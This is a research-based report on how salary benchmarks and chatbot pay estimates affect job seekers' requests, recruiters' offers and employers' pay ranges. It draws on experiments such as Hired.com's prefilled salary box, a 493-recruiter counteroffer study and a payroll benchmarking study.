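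Evidence from real negotiations comes mostly from sales. All but eight of the 374 results in the 2025 meta-analysis came from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises. A separate study, summarized by ESMT Berlin, examined 26 million negotiations on eBay. Lower first offers from buyers were associated with lower final prices, as in the laboratory, but ambitious offers also raised the risk of no deal, and that risk did not rise at a constant rate. Unlike an eBay seller, who can ignore a low bid and never deal with the buyer again, a manager who agrees to a salary will usually have to work with the person who asked for it.

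## Do job seekers ask for more or less after seeing a pay figure?

Seeing a pay figure can lead job seekers to ask for more or less, depending on what they believed beforehand. When a hiring website showed software engineers the typical offer for someone like them, women asked for 3.2% more and men for about the same as before. The website based the typical offer on real job offers, not on a chatbot's estimate. A 267-person trial of AI coaching for workplace negotiations measured how people felt about negotiating, not how much they asked for.

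### What people expect without a figure

Many employees assume that another employer would pay them about what they earn now. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) asked employed people in Germany to imagine that they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. About 41% expected exactly the same pay, and respondents on average expected 1.2% less.

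The researchers checked these expectations against administrative pay records. They looked at coworkers who had left the same employer and claimed unemployment benefits before starting a new job, since most of them had probably not chosen to leave. Where these coworkers' pay had risen by 10%, workers expected only about 1% more than workers at firms where it had not changed. A statistical model based on many more job changes gave almost the same result.

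Jäger and colleagues call this anchoring, but they mean only that people's expectations are too close to their current pay. This could be sensible, because someone who knows little about other employers has reason to treat their own salary as a clue. But it is costly for people whose employers pay badly. Workers at firms about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points.

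Unemployed people tend to make the opposite mistake and expect too much. *The Accuracy of Job Seekers' Wage Expectations* (2023) found that they expected their next job to pay 5.1% more than their last one, on average, while the wages of similar workers suggested a 12.1% drop, which made their expectations about a fifth too high. The same accurate answer from a chatbot could therefore lead an underpaid employee to ask for more and someone who has just lost a job to ask for less.

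### Correcting the belief

In 2022, Jäger and colleagues ran an online experiment with 2,468 full-time employees in Germany. Each participant guessed the average pay of workers of the same gender, age, occupation, region and education, and earned a €1 bonus for a guess within €100 of the true average. About half of them then saw the true average beside their own pay and their guess. Everyone answered questions about their plans for the next year.

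For every 10 percentage points by which people had underestimated similar workers' pay, seeing the true figure had these effects:

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Error in estimating similar workers' pay | 5.3 points smaller |
| Pay they expected in a new job | 4.9 points higher |
| Chance of asking for a raise | 2.1 points higher |
| Size of the raise they planned to request | 0.5 to 0.6 points higher |

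People who had overestimated similar workers' pay tended to adjust downward. Participants moved their estimates about halfway to the true figure and applied most of that change to their own prospects, but little of it carried over to the raise they planned to request. Someone who earns €40,000 and underestimated similar workers' pay by 10% would plan to ask for only €200 to €240 more after seeing the true figure.

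That estimate is probably low for job seekers. These participants were thinking about a raise from their current employer, and the average includes many who were unlikely to ask for one. A candidate who has to name a salary for a new job can use a market figure directly.

*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) used four methods to estimate the effect on plans to negotiate. One estimate was 30% to 40% larger than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on the method.

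The evidence on reservation wages is mixed. In the German experiment, the pay figure had almost no effect on how large a pay cut would make people quit. But *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) found that a motivational message led some job seekers to raise their reservation wages, and that the response depended on whether they had started above or below a benchmark. The paper interprets this as a sign that people treated the benchmark as a reference point.

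OpenAI cites the German experiment as a reason to expect that chatbots can help workers. But the participants saw a much more specific figure than the national averages in WorkerBench, OpenAI's accuracy test. Their figure also took gender into account, so if women in an occupation are underpaid, a woman would see a figure that includes the underpayment.

### A salary already filled in

The closest parallel to a chatbot's suggestion is a change that Hired.com, a recruitment website used mostly for engineering jobs, made to one of its forms in 2018. Candidates post a profile that includes their ask, which is their answer to the question "What base salary are you looking for in your next role?" A company that invites a candidate to interview must include a bid, the salary it would be willing to pay. The bid isn't binding, but it gives researchers a record of how employers respond to each ask.

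In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Roussille (2024) studied more than 110,000 candidates on the site. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, a difference of $3,830 a year.

At first, candidates typed their ask into an empty box. From mid-2018, Hired filled the box with the median bid over the previous 12 months for candidates with the same job title, experience and preferred location. Candidates could change the number, and Hired didn't tell companies about the new form. Roussille compared San Francisco software engineers who created or updated their profiles before and after the change:

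| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the ask | +3.2% | about zero |
| Change in employers' bids | +2.6% | about zero |

A woman who would otherwise have asked for $130,000 would ask for about $4,200 more. If her bids would also have been about $130,000, they would rise by about $3,400. The gender gaps in asks and bids both disappeared.

Candidates didn't simply copy the median, since the salaries they asked for didn't cluster there. Roussille suggests that people have a rough idea of how they compare with other candidates and choose a salary to match. Women had underestimated what the market paid, and seeing the median corrected that. A woman who considered herself better than the typical candidate could still ask for more than the median.

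Still, the figure had some effect on what candidates asked for. Hired's median took account of experience but not education, so candidates with different degrees saw the same figure. Other things being equal, a bachelor's degree added about 6% to the ask before the change and about 4% afterwards, while the differences between experience levels grew. A chatbot that considers only a job title and a city could similarly lead people to undervalue their other qualifications.

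When the new form raised a group's asks by 1%, the amounts employers bid for that group rose by about 0.91%. The number of bids women received relative to men did not fall noticeably. It rose by an estimated 0.19 bids per candidate (95% confidence interval, −0.17 to 0.55), compared with an average of 4.8.

The effect on final salaries is much less certain, because the analysis included only 2,476 of them. Women's final pay rose by an estimated 1.9% relative to men's, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 9%. The study also had no control group, so another change in 2018 could have contributed, although women's asks jumped when the form changed and the candidates' qualifications stayed similar.

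Like Hired, a chatbot can give a candidate a single figure for a particular job and place just before the candidate decides what to ask for. But Hired's figure was the median of recent bids from the companies that would see the ask, while a chatbot's figure may come from another country or an earlier year. A chatbot user also has to decide whether to mention the figure to an employer at all.

Hired's test can't show what happens when the figure is wrong. Men may have kept asking for the same pay because the median roughly matched what they already believed. If the box had shown a number 15% too high, they might have asked for more too. Roussille also cautions that the pay women asked for rose by only a few percent and did not overtake men's, so companies might have responded differently to a larger increase.

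### A range can have a different effect

Hired had tried showing candidates pay data before, with worse results. Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap* describes a test in which thousands of candidates saw the salary range for people with similar experience, job titles and locations. Women tended to place themselves in the lower half of the range and men in the upper half. Women who saw the range asked for 9.3% less than comparable men, a wider gap than among candidates who saw no data. Hired then considered replacing the range with a single number.

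The two results are consistent if people use pay data as Roussille suggests. A range shows what the market pays but leaves candidates to decide where they belong in it, so differences in confidence can lead to differences in pay. A median gives everyone the same starting point. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Hired ran the two versions at different times and Quartz gives few details of the first.

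Chatbots often recommend ranges too, including the very wide ones in the audit by Born and colleagues. Two equally qualified people could see the same range and ask for very different salaries, even if the chatbot treated men and women identically, which those in the audit did not.

### Learning that other people negotiate

A chatbot may also affect pay by making negotiation seem normal. In *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes*, Cortés, French and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of information about negotiation on business students who graduated from Boston University between 2018 and 2020. Before the job search began, two-thirds of the students learned that men among recent graduates had been 1.6 times as likely as women to negotiate their first offer, and that negotiating had raised starting pay by about 12%. They also saw a chart of how that pay difference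 could grow over a career. They did not receive a market salary for any job.

The information immediately raised the students' stated likelihood of negotiating pay by 11 percentage points for men and 9 points for women. In a follow-up about seven months after graduation, about 20% of men who had not seen the information reported negotiating, and men who had seen it were 12 points more likely to have done so. On average, women who had seen the information were no more likely to have negotiated than women who had not.

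The extra negotiations didn't help the men much. About half of the men who negotiated after seeing the information failed to improve their offer, compared with one in five of those who negotiated without seeing it. About 16% of all the men in each group negotiated successfully, so the information seems to have persuaded men to ask in cases where asking didn't work.

The average for women combines two opposite effects. Women who had underestimated how often women negotiated, relative to men, became more likely to negotiate, and those who had overestimated it became less likely to. Some women in the comparison group had heard the information from classmates, which would make its measured effect smaller than the real one.

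The study also suggests that surveys of people's plans can overstate how often they negotiate. Men initially put their chance of negotiating at 61% on average, but only about 20% of those who didn't see the information negotiated. If the German employees were equally optimistic, seeing a pay figure would change what they actually requested less than it changed what they planned to request.

### Encouragement and coaching

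Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Pushing the Envelope*, compared two ways of helping job seekers in the US technology industry negotiate. The job seekers used levels.fyi, a website that publishes pay data. One treatment was a short message encouraging them to negotiate, which said that companies expect it, that they shouldn't feel guilty, and that in a recent survey 42% of people had tried to negotiate and 85% of those had succeeded.

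The other treatment was a large discount on personal coaching. For $250 instead of $1,250 or $2,450, depending on seniority, participants could have three months of help from an experienced negotiation coach, including advice on emails to employers. The main results were:

| Outcome | Without the treatment | With the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to negotiate (encouragement) | 53.7% | 61.0% |
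| Got a better offer (encouragement) | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| Bought coaching (discount) | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The discount raised the share of people who tried to negotiate by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But hardly anyone bought the coaching, so this result is weak evidence about whether it works. The researchers therefore recruited a second group of 1,586 people through a link beside the website's button for booking a coach. In this group the discount raised purchases by 24 points but negotiation attempts by just 1.4 points, which was also not significant. Apparently, most people who wanted a coach would have negotiated anyway.

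Encouragement raised the share of people who got a better offer almost as much as it raised the share who tried to negotiate, so most of the additional attempts probably succeeded. The effect was mainly among people who had underestimated how common or successful negotiation was, and it appeared to be about three times as large for women as for men. When the researchers described the experiment to 117 academic experts, most predicted that coaching would do more than encouragement.

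One interpretation is that permission to negotiate matters more than knowing the right number. An experiment by Leibbrandt and List, which OpenAI cites, supports the part about permission. Stating in a job advertisement that pay was negotiable nearly tripled the share of applicants who started a negotiation.

But the participants in Cullen and colleagues' experiment had signed up for a salary data website, so people in every group already had access to pay figures. The experiment therefore can't show that having a figure is unimportant. Encouragement might help much less when someone has no idea what the job pays.

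A trial in Thailand by Chotiputsilp and Kim, which Cortés and colleagues describe, points the other way. Job seekers who received salary information later reported higher salaries. Those who also received negotiation training negotiated more but reported lower earnings. On Hired, seeing a pay figure, without any encouragement, was enough to raise the salaries women asked for.

Encouragement may mainly affect whether people ask for more pay, while a pay figure may mainly affect how much they ask for. A chatbot can give both in one answer, as it did for the manager in Korn Ferry's example.

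The encouraging message cited a success rate of 85%, but among participants who received neither treatment, only 48.2% of those who negotiated got better terms. The message still helped, because asking was usually worthwhile even at the lower rate. An inflated salary figure from a chatbot is riskier than an overstated success rate, because it affects how much people ask for as well as whether they ask.

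### When negotiating does not pay

People who avoid negotiating may have good reasons. Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund (2018), in *Knowing When to Ask*, compared people who had to negotiate with people who could choose whether to. In their laboratory experiment, one participant played a worker and another a firm, and the two divided the money they had jointly earned. The worker contributed $10, $15 or $20, depending on how well they had performed a short task.

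A computer suggested a wage close to the worker's contribution. Some workers could accept it or try to negotiate a higher one, while others always had to negotiate. If a worker and firm couldn't agree within three minutes, the worker received $5 less than the suggested wage, and the firm also lost $5.

Exley and colleagues ran a negotiation experiment with 292 participants at Stanford University and then repeated it with 398 at the University of Pittsburgh. Workers who had the choice negotiated about 70% of the time and gained between $1.23 and $1.31 on average when they did. Women mostly avoided the negotiations that would have lost them money, so forcing them to negotiate left them worse off. Men were no better at choosing when to negotiate.

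The $5 penalty was large compared with what the workers contributed, and it applied every time a negotiation failed. A real employer who turns down a request will often repeat the original offer. This difference could explain why encouragement to negotiate helped technology workers while compulsory negotiation hurt people in the laboratory. The Boston University men fall between these two groups, since their additional attempts mostly failed but may have done them little harm.

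The laboratory workers also knew exactly what they had contributed and what they would receive if they didn't negotiate, whereas job seekers have to estimate both. Suppose an employer offers $90,000 for a job that typically pays $90,000, and a chatbot puts typical pay at $100,000. A candidate who is normally good at judging when to ask for more would think this fair offer was low and might start a negotiation they would otherwise have avoided. If the chatbot's estimate was $80,000, the same candidate might miss a good opportunity to negotiate.

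### Practicing with an AI coach

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. The researchers built an AI coach called Trucey and assigned 134 people to use it, 66 to use ordinary ChatGPT and 67 to use a written handbook. Trucey asked participants about their real supervisor's personality, gave advice in small steps and then played the supervisor in a rehearsal.

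Trucey reduced people's fear of negotiating more than ChatGPT did, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. But people found the handbook easier to use than either AI system and felt more empowered by it. In interviews with 15 people, participants said the handbook was comprehensive and easy to review, while the AI advice was wordy and arrived in pieces, though they valued the chance to rehearse.

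*Not My Truce* (Duddu, Parekh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, divided the same 267 people into three personality groups. The most outgoing and emotionally stable group gained most from the handbook. People who were more reserved and less open to new experiences gained more confidence in their abilities from Trucey than from ChatGPT. People who were anxious and less conscientious or agreeable changed little with any of the three tools.

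These differences need confirmation in a new sample because only 66 people used ChatGPT, an average of 22 per personality group. The two papers also name different OpenAI models as the basis for Trucey, so it isn't clear which one the participants used.

Neither paper's main results include what participants later asked for or earned. Less fear might lead to more requests, but the Boston University students show that feeling ready to negotiate can be only weakly linked to doing it. The trial tested coaching as a whole, so it can't show how much weight people give a chatbot's salary figure.

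### How far might people follow the number?

Researchers can measure reliance on advice by how far people move from their own estimate towards the one they receive. If a candidate thinks a job pays $80,000, hears $100,000 from a chatbot and then changes their estimate to $90,000, they have moved halfway. The German employees moved about that far when they saw the average pay of similar workers. If job seekers relied on a chatbot as much, an answer that was $10,000 too high would raise an otherwise accurate estimate by about $5,000.

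Job seekers might trust a chatbot's pay figure a lot or only a little. Duddu and colleagues cite studies in which people resisted advice from algorithms even when it was better than the alternative, and others in which personalized AI strongly influenced people's judgment over time. A salary figure may be especially persuasive because the user asked for it and often has little else to compare it with. The workers who told Payscale that AI had raised their expectations evidently gave it some weight, but the survey did not measure how much.

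An experiment could measure how pay figures affect requests without deliberately giving anyone a false figure. Chatbots already give different answers to the same pay question, so researchers could randomly assign job seekers to different chatbots and record what each person believed about pay beforehand and how much they asked for afterwards. If people given higher estimates also asked for more, the difference would show how much of a chatbot's error carries over into the pay people request from employers. The chatbots would need to give similar advice about whether to negotiate, or researchers couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of encouragement.

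In OpenAI's sample answers, the chatbot invites users to rely on the pay figure. In three of the six, it calls a benchmark an "anchor". It tells a nurse considering a move to Chicago to use the local figure as "your anchor" when comparing cities, though it also warns against treating it as a likely offer. It gives the would-be assistant store manager a "practical local anchor".

The third answer tells the nursing assistant in Houston to treat $36,940 as a "realistic market anchor" and not to expect pay at the high end. OpenAI evidently uses "anchor" to mean a sensible reference point, but the word also describes the risk that the figure will pull the person's request toward it. If a local hospital would have paid $40,000, following the advice could mean asking for about $3,000 too little.

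## How do recruiters respond to high and low salary requests?

Recruiters usually offer more to candidates who ask for more, but they also reject more of them. In an experiment with 493 recruiters, raising the request by about $28,000 raised the recommended salary by $14,567 and the rejection rate from 7.7% to 12.1%. Candidates who give low figures tend to get lower offers but fewer rejections. In another experiment, recruiters offered 68 cents less for each dollar less that a candidate currently earned, but were somewhat more likely to call back candidates who looked cheaper to hire.

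### An experiment with 493 recruiters

In *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*, Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026) tested how recruiters react when a candidate counters a job offer with a higher salary figure. Between May and November 2024, they posed as a fast-growing software company and hired recruiters in the United States and Canada from a freelance platform. About three-quarters of the recruiters had at least five years' experience.

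Each recruiter judged 16 fictitious candidates for software engineering jobs. The company told the recruiters that every candidate had passed its technical tests and had an informal offer of $130,000. Its salary range was $115,000 to $155,000, though it would consider going outside that for exceptional people. The recruiters then saw each candidate's résumé and counteroffer, and recommended what to do.

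The researchers randomly gave each candidate a male or female name and a counteroffer either within the range or above it. Counteroffers above the range were about $28,000, or 20%, higher on average, which implies averages of roughly $168,000 and $140,000. The 7,749 evaluations gave these results:

| Recruiters' response | Request within range | Request above range |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary | $138,184 | $152,775 |
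| Accepted the counteroffer | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| Rejected the candidate | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Recommended a senior position | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| Estimate of the candidate's best other offer | $139,606 | $152,907 |
| Estimate of the candidate's current salary | $125,237 | $137,407 |
| Thought the candidate would probably accept | 89.3% | 72.3% |

After adjustment for differences between résumés, the recommended salary rose by $14,567, or 52% of the $28,000 increase in the request. On Hired.com, by contrast, employers' bids rose almost in proportion to women's requests, but those requests had risen by only about 3%. Recruiters in the new experiment also granted a larger share of small requests. Candidates who asked for about $10,000 more than the original offer got roughly $8,000 more, while those who asked for about $38,000 more got roughly $23,000 more.

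The salary range probably limited the larger figure. Recommendations for candidates who asked for too much still averaged about $2,000 below the company's maximum. If the range had ended at $145,000, the same requests might have raised salaries by less and led to more rejections.

### What recruiters infer from a high request

A high request could suggest to a recruiter that a candidate is unusually skilled, or that another employer is willing to pay more. Chotiputsilp and colleagues modeled how these two beliefs affect the recruiter's recommendation. A recruiter who thinks the candidate has better offers elsewhere must recommend a higher salary to compete. A recruiter who thinks the candidate is more skilled has a reason to recommend a senior position. If the recruiter believes the candidate has better offers but not more skill, rejection is more likely because the candidate costs more to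 hire and is no more valuable.

In the model, the salary that a recruiter aims for is a weighted average:

target salary = α × estimated best other offer + (1 − α) × the company's usual pay

The researchers estimated α at 0.91, so the recruiters' salary recommendations depended almost entirely on what they thought another employer would pay. The raw averages fit this, since the recommended salary for requests above the range was within $150 of the estimated best other offer.

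The effect on perceived skill was much smaller. The share of candidates recruiters rated highly for initiative rose from 81.4% to 84.4%. Ratings for technical skills rose by about 2 percentage points and ratings for teamwork by about 1, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Anchoring could explain part of this pattern. A recruiter who has just read "$168,000" may write down higher numbers for everything measured in dollars, including the candidate's current salary, without reasoning about other employers. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the salary and the estimated offers would rise together under either one. In a survey afterwards, 55% of the recruiters said a counteroffer was informative about a candidate's other options and 62% said it was informative about current salary, so at least some of them were making the inference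 deliberately.

The inference was wrong in this experiment because the researchers had assigned the requests at random, so candidates who asked for more were no more skilled or sought after than the rest. Similarly, a candidate who repeats a chatbot's overestimate asks for more without necessarily being more skilled or sought after.

### Men and women

Asking for more raised the recommended salary by about the same amount for women ($14,374) as for men ($14,735). The differences were in the other decisions:

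| | Women, within range | Women, above range | Men, within range | Men, above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 6.6% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Recommended for a senior position | 59.0% | 64.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |

The rejection rate was higher for candidates who asked for salaries above the range than for those who made modest requests, by 5.9 percentage points among women and 3.3 among men. Recruiters rejected nearly the same share of women and men who asked for salaries above the range. The increase was larger for women mainly because recruiters rejected a smaller share of women than men who made modest requests. The experiment is therefore as consistent with recruiters penalizing men for low requests as with recruiters penalizing women for high ones.

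The evidence of a gender difference is stronger for senior positions than for rejections. A high request made men 11.6 percentage points more likely to be recommended for a senior position and women 5.8 points more likely, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005). The difference in rejections only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and it could be due to chance because the researchers compared men and women on 11 outcomes.

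Perceived skill could explain both differences. Recruiters rated men's technical skills, teamwork and initiative more highly when the men asked for more, but women's ratings barely changed. In the researchers' model, differences in recruiters' beliefs account for about two-thirds of the gap in senior recommendations. Chotiputsilp and colleagues conclude that encouraging women to negotiate isn't enough if employers interpret the same behavior differently. Posting the salary range in the job advertisement narrowed the gap in senior recommendations.

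The researchers also report that women's extra rejection penalty came entirely from recruiters who tended to favor men. They measured this tendency from each recruiter's favorite candidates, using six résumés left out of the main comparison. The estimate behind this claim is significant only at the 10% level, so it needs confirmation. Male and female recruiters did not differ in how they treated men's and women's requests.

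### How much to ask for

If a rejected candidate counts as earning nothing, the average recommended salary was higher for requests above the range (about $134,300) than for those within it (about $127,500). These averages don't identify the best request, because each group includes a wide span of figures and someone who badly needs the job may care more about avoiding rejection than about the average salary.

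Chotiputsilp and colleagues used their model to estimate the counteroffer that best balances a higher salary against a lower chance of being hired:

| Candidate's attitude to risk | Best counteroffer for women | Best counteroffer for men |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 12.3% above the offer | 29.6% above |
| Dislikes risk | 11.9% above | 20.8% above |
| Especially dislikes falling below the original offer | 11.9% above | 20.8% above |

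For an offer of $130,000, the best request would be about $146,000 for a woman, which is within the company's range, and between $157,000 and $168,500 for a man, which is above it. According to the researchers, the gap arises because a high request lowers a woman's chance of being hired more than a man's, not because it raises her salary less.

These estimates are too uncertain to justify giving men and women different salary advice. They could be used to defend chatbots that recommend lower salaries to women, because the best counteroffer is at least $11,000 lower for women than for men, while the average gap in the target salaries chatbots recommended was $5,820 in the audit by Born and colleagues. But the audit covered other occupations, and the best counteroffer for men changes by more than $11,000 depending on the assumption about risk.

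The experiment also differs from real hiring in ways that probably made the recruiters more generous. They were outside consultants paid by the hour, they were spending a fictitious company's money, and no one was actually hired. The company was hiring many engineers at once and had invited exceptions to its salary range. For a nurse or a shop supervisor on a fixed pay scale, asking for 20% more might not raise the offer at all.

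### How often employers reject people who ask for more

All 16 candidates in each batch had made a counteroffer and none had accepted $130,000, so the experiment compared high requests with low ones. The 12.1% rejection rate therefore doesn't measure the risk of negotiating. A high request raised the risk of rejection by about 4.5 percentage points. That increase is smaller than the fall in deals after ambitious first offers in laboratory negotiations, perhaps because the candidates in this experiment already had an offer.

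In *But what if I lose the offer?*, Hart, Bear and Ren (2024) used seven studies with more than 3,000 participants to examine candidates' fear that they will lose a job offer if they negotiate. Candidates thought it highly likely that an employer would withdraw an offer if they negotiated, while managers were more flexible. According to George Mason University (2024), the hiring managers in the research had made an average of 26.9 job offers during their careers and had seen an average of 1.73 withdrawn after a candidate negotiated.

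That is 6.4% of all offers, but many candidates presumably never negotiated. If half of the candidates did, about 13% of negotiations ended in a withdrawn offer. If only 30% did, as in ZipRecruiter's survey of new hires, the share would be about 21%. The managers were relying on memory, and a few who withdrew many offers could have raised the average. Candidates may well overestimate the risk, but these figures don't show that it is negligible.

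They also don't show how the risk depends on the amount requested. An employer who would tolerate a request for 5% more might withdraw the offer after a request for 40% more. A candidate could end up asking for that much if a chatbot confuses a small company's pay with Google's.

### When the figure is low

Most research on low figures concerns candidates' past pay rather than the pay they requested. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) hired 256 recruiters to evaluate 2,048 fictitious applications for a software engineering job. Only some applicants stated their current salary, which the researchers randomly set near the 25th or the 75th percentile for engineers at the applicant's current employer.

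For each applicant, the recruiters chose a take-it-or-leave-it salary offer and decided whether to recommend a callback, which meant taking the application further. They had more reason to keep salaries down than the recruiters in the 2026 experiment, because they were told they would get a bonus for each successful hire, slightly smaller if the salary was large.

Each extra dollar of stated current salary raised the offer by 68 cents. An engineer who stated a salary of $90,000 would get an offer about $6,800 lower than an identical engineer who stated $100,000. Recruiters' estimates of competing offers rose by 77 cents per dollar, and the most they thought the company should pay rose by 65 cents. As in the 2026 experiment, the stated salary influenced recruiters' beliefs about other employers more than their beliefs about the candidate's value. In the published version, Agan, Cowgill and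 Gee (2025) report that an extra dollar of stated salary had similar effects for men and women.

Applicants who disclosed pay near the 25th percentile received about the same offers as those who disclosed nothing, because recruiters assumed that people who didn't disclose their pay earned little. Disclosing pay near the 75th percentile raised the offer by about $11,800. Recruiters may be less suspicious of candidates who don't name a desired salary, since waiting for the employer's offer is common advice. If so, requesting too little because of a chatbot's underestimate could hurt a candidate more than naming no figure.

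A lower figure had one advantage for applicants who stated salaries above $70,000, since each extra $10,000 reduced their chance of a callback by 4 percentage points (applicants who stated no salary had a callback rate of 64%). In the full sample, the decline wasn't statistically significant. The researchers interpret it as a response to price, with recruiters seeing less to gain from pursuing someone they would have to outbid other employers to hire.

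A low figure from the past can also weaken a higher request. In *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, Barach and Horton (2020) studied an online freelance marketplace where applicants bid an hourly wage and employers could normally see each applicant's past wages. For two weeks in late 2014, the platform hid past wages from about half of the 5,922 employers who posted jobs. The applicants didn't know this, so they had no reason to change their bids.

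Employers who couldn't see applicants' past wages looked at about 7% more applicants and questioned more of them. They hired someone for 43% of jobs, compared with 40% for employers who could see past wages, and the people they hired had earned 13% less in the past. They rated the finished work no worse, although the estimates were imprecise.

When employers and workers bargained, workers got 96% of their original bid if employers couldn't see their past wages and 88% if employers could. On a bid of $20 an hour, that is $19.20 instead of $17.60. The gain from hiding past wages seemed largest for workers who charged the least. But bargaining was rare, and the comparison is based on only about 200 hires, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

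Low past pay helped software engineers get callbacks in one experiment but hurt freelancers' chances of being hired in the other. This is probably because the freelancers had already named a price, so their past wages mainly affected how good employers thought they were and whether the price looked too high. The software engineers hadn't named a price, so recruiters used their current salary to guess how much it would take to hire them.

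Many US states now restrict questions about past pay, which may make a candidate's own request more important. *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps* (Sran, Vetter and Walsh, 2020) compared states that introduced such bans at different times. Wages rose for both men and women, which fits the idea that a visible past salary weakens workers' bargaining position. But hiring fell, whereas the freelance employers had hired slightly more. The freelance change lasted only two weeks and workers didn't know about it, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent law.

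### Would a chatbot's figure carry less weight?

If a high request works because recruiters take it as a sign of other offers, it should work less well when they suspect it came from a chatbot, since people with no other offers can get a figure that way too. Chotiputsilp and colleagues varied the size of the request but not its source, so their experiment doesn't test this directly.

The salary-disclosure experiment gives some indirect evidence that recruiters discount numbers they consider uninformative. Agan and colleagues built a gender gap into the stated salaries. Recruiters raised a man's offer by 48 cents for each extra dollar he earned because of that gap, compared with 73 cents for each extra dollar a candidate earned for reasons unrelated to gender or employer. No one told recruiters why any candidate earned more, so they seem to have guessed that part of men's higher pay was not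 very informative about the individual. If recruiters treated chatbot figures similarly, an inflated request would lose some but not all of its effect.

Widespread use of chatbots could also weaken requests. If every candidate asks for $150,000 because the same chatbot recommended it, the figure no longer distinguishes them. Chotiputsilp and colleagues varied how many of the 16 candidates asked for more than the range allowed. When a quarter did, 67% of recruiters rated the whole group as high quality, and when three-quarters did, 74% gave that rating. More high requests apparently didn't make recruiters more skeptical of the group, but the recruiters had no reason to think that the candidates had all consulted the same source.

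A suspicious recruiter might also check the figure against official pay data. If the data support it, the candidate's use of a chatbot may not matter, because the request is then a claim about the market rather than about the candidate's other offers. If the data don't support it, the recruiter can ask whether another employer has offered that much, and a candidate who relied only on the chatbot would have to say no.

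## What happens when employers set pay from a benchmark or a chatbot?

Employers tend to move pay towards a market figure once they see one. When 586 US firms gained access to a payroll company's salary benchmarks, the gap between starting pay and the benchmark shrank by about 25% in the jobs they looked up. No published study appears to have run this test on a chatbot's estimates. If employers also followed a chatbot's estimates, one error could affect the pay of everyone they hired for a job, whereas a candidate's wrong figure affects only one negotiation.

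### From job title to offer

An employer that uses market data normally starts by matching its job to one in a salary survey. It then chooses a point in the market's pay distribution, such as the median or the 75th percentile, and builds a pay range around it. Where the offer falls in that range depends on the candidate.

Suppose a company finds that the market median for a job is $100,000 and decides to pay within 15% of that, from $85,000 to $115,000. A manager might offer $90,000 to someone new to the work and $110,000 to someone who has done it for years.

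Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022), in *What's My Employee Worth?*, surveyed US human resources professionals. Of the 2,085 who helped to set salaries, 87.6% used benchmarks. Most drew on several sources, including industry surveys (68%), free websites (58%) and government data (37%). They used the median far more than any other statistic. Only 37% consulted a benchmark for every new hire, and some said they used one mainly for jobs they had little experience of filling.

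The survey took place in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But more than half of these employers already relied partly on free websites, which a chatbot can easily replace.

### How an error reaches the offer

A manager can ask a chatbot to help with any of these steps, from matching the job to suggesting an offer. Matching is difficult because employers use job titles differently. Payscale points out that an "account executive" is fairly senior in a sales organization but junior at a public relations firm. The payroll company in the benchmarking study used machine learning to recognize that "warehouse handler" and "material handler" could be the same job, then asked clients to approve the matches. A chatbot given only a job title has to make a similar match, and the user may never see which job it used.

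The table shows how some common mistakes would change the range in the example above. The sizes of the mistakes are invented, except for the last, which is about how far a two-year-old average for nurses would be below current pay.

| Mistake | Benchmark | Pay range |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $85,000 to $115,000 |
| Matched to a better-paid job | $120,000 | $102,000 to $138,000 |
| Matched to a more junior level | $85,000 | $72,250 to $97,750 |
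| Figure from a more expensive city | $115,000 | $97,750 to $132,250 |
| Figure from two years ago | $93,000 | $79,050 to $106,950 |

A wide pay range doesn't protect the company, because the whole range moves with the benchmark. After the first mistake, even the least experienced hire would earn more than the market median.

Mistakes can also partly cancel out. A two-year-old figure from the more expensive city would be only about 7% too high, because the age of the data would offset half of the location error. The result would look reasonable, so the company might not check it.

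An error can also change the company's pay policy without anyone noticing. In Payscale's software developer example, an employer that wanted to pay the average but used the higher of ChatGPT's two figures, $133,490, would be paying close to the 75th percentile in Payscale's data.

If a manager uses a chatbot only to decide what to offer one candidate, the damage is more limited because the existing pay range still applies. But the wording of the question then matters more. ChatGPT recommended lower pay when the hiring manager asked than when the candidate did, and details about the candidate can also change the answer.

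Payscale asked ChatGPT what to pay a "female" data scientist in Seattle's technology industry and got $160,000 to $175,000 for someone with at least seven years' experience. When Payscale asked about men, the range was $180,000 to $220,000. ChatGPT added a warning that pay shouldn't depend on gender but left the lower range unchanged. This was a single conversation, so some of the difference could be due to chance. An employer can avoid the problem by leaving gender out of the prompt, since a benchmark describes only the job.

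### The salary-benchmarking study

The best evidence on how employers use market figures comes from the largest US payroll company, which turned its clients' pay records into a search tool. Users typed in a job title and saw what other employers paid, with the median base salary shown most prominently.

Cullen and colleagues compared 586 firms that gained access to the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not. They examined people hired between January 2017 and March 2020, within 15 months of the date each firm got the tool. Account managers introduced it to clients in a largely arbitrary order, so a firm's access probably had little to do with any plan to change its pay.

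For each new hire, the researchers measured how far the starting salary was from the benchmark, in either direction. The average gaps were:

| New hires | Number | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|---|
| In jobs the firm looked up | 5,266 | 19.8% | 14.9% |
| In other jobs at the same firms | 39,686 | 20.8% | 22.0% |
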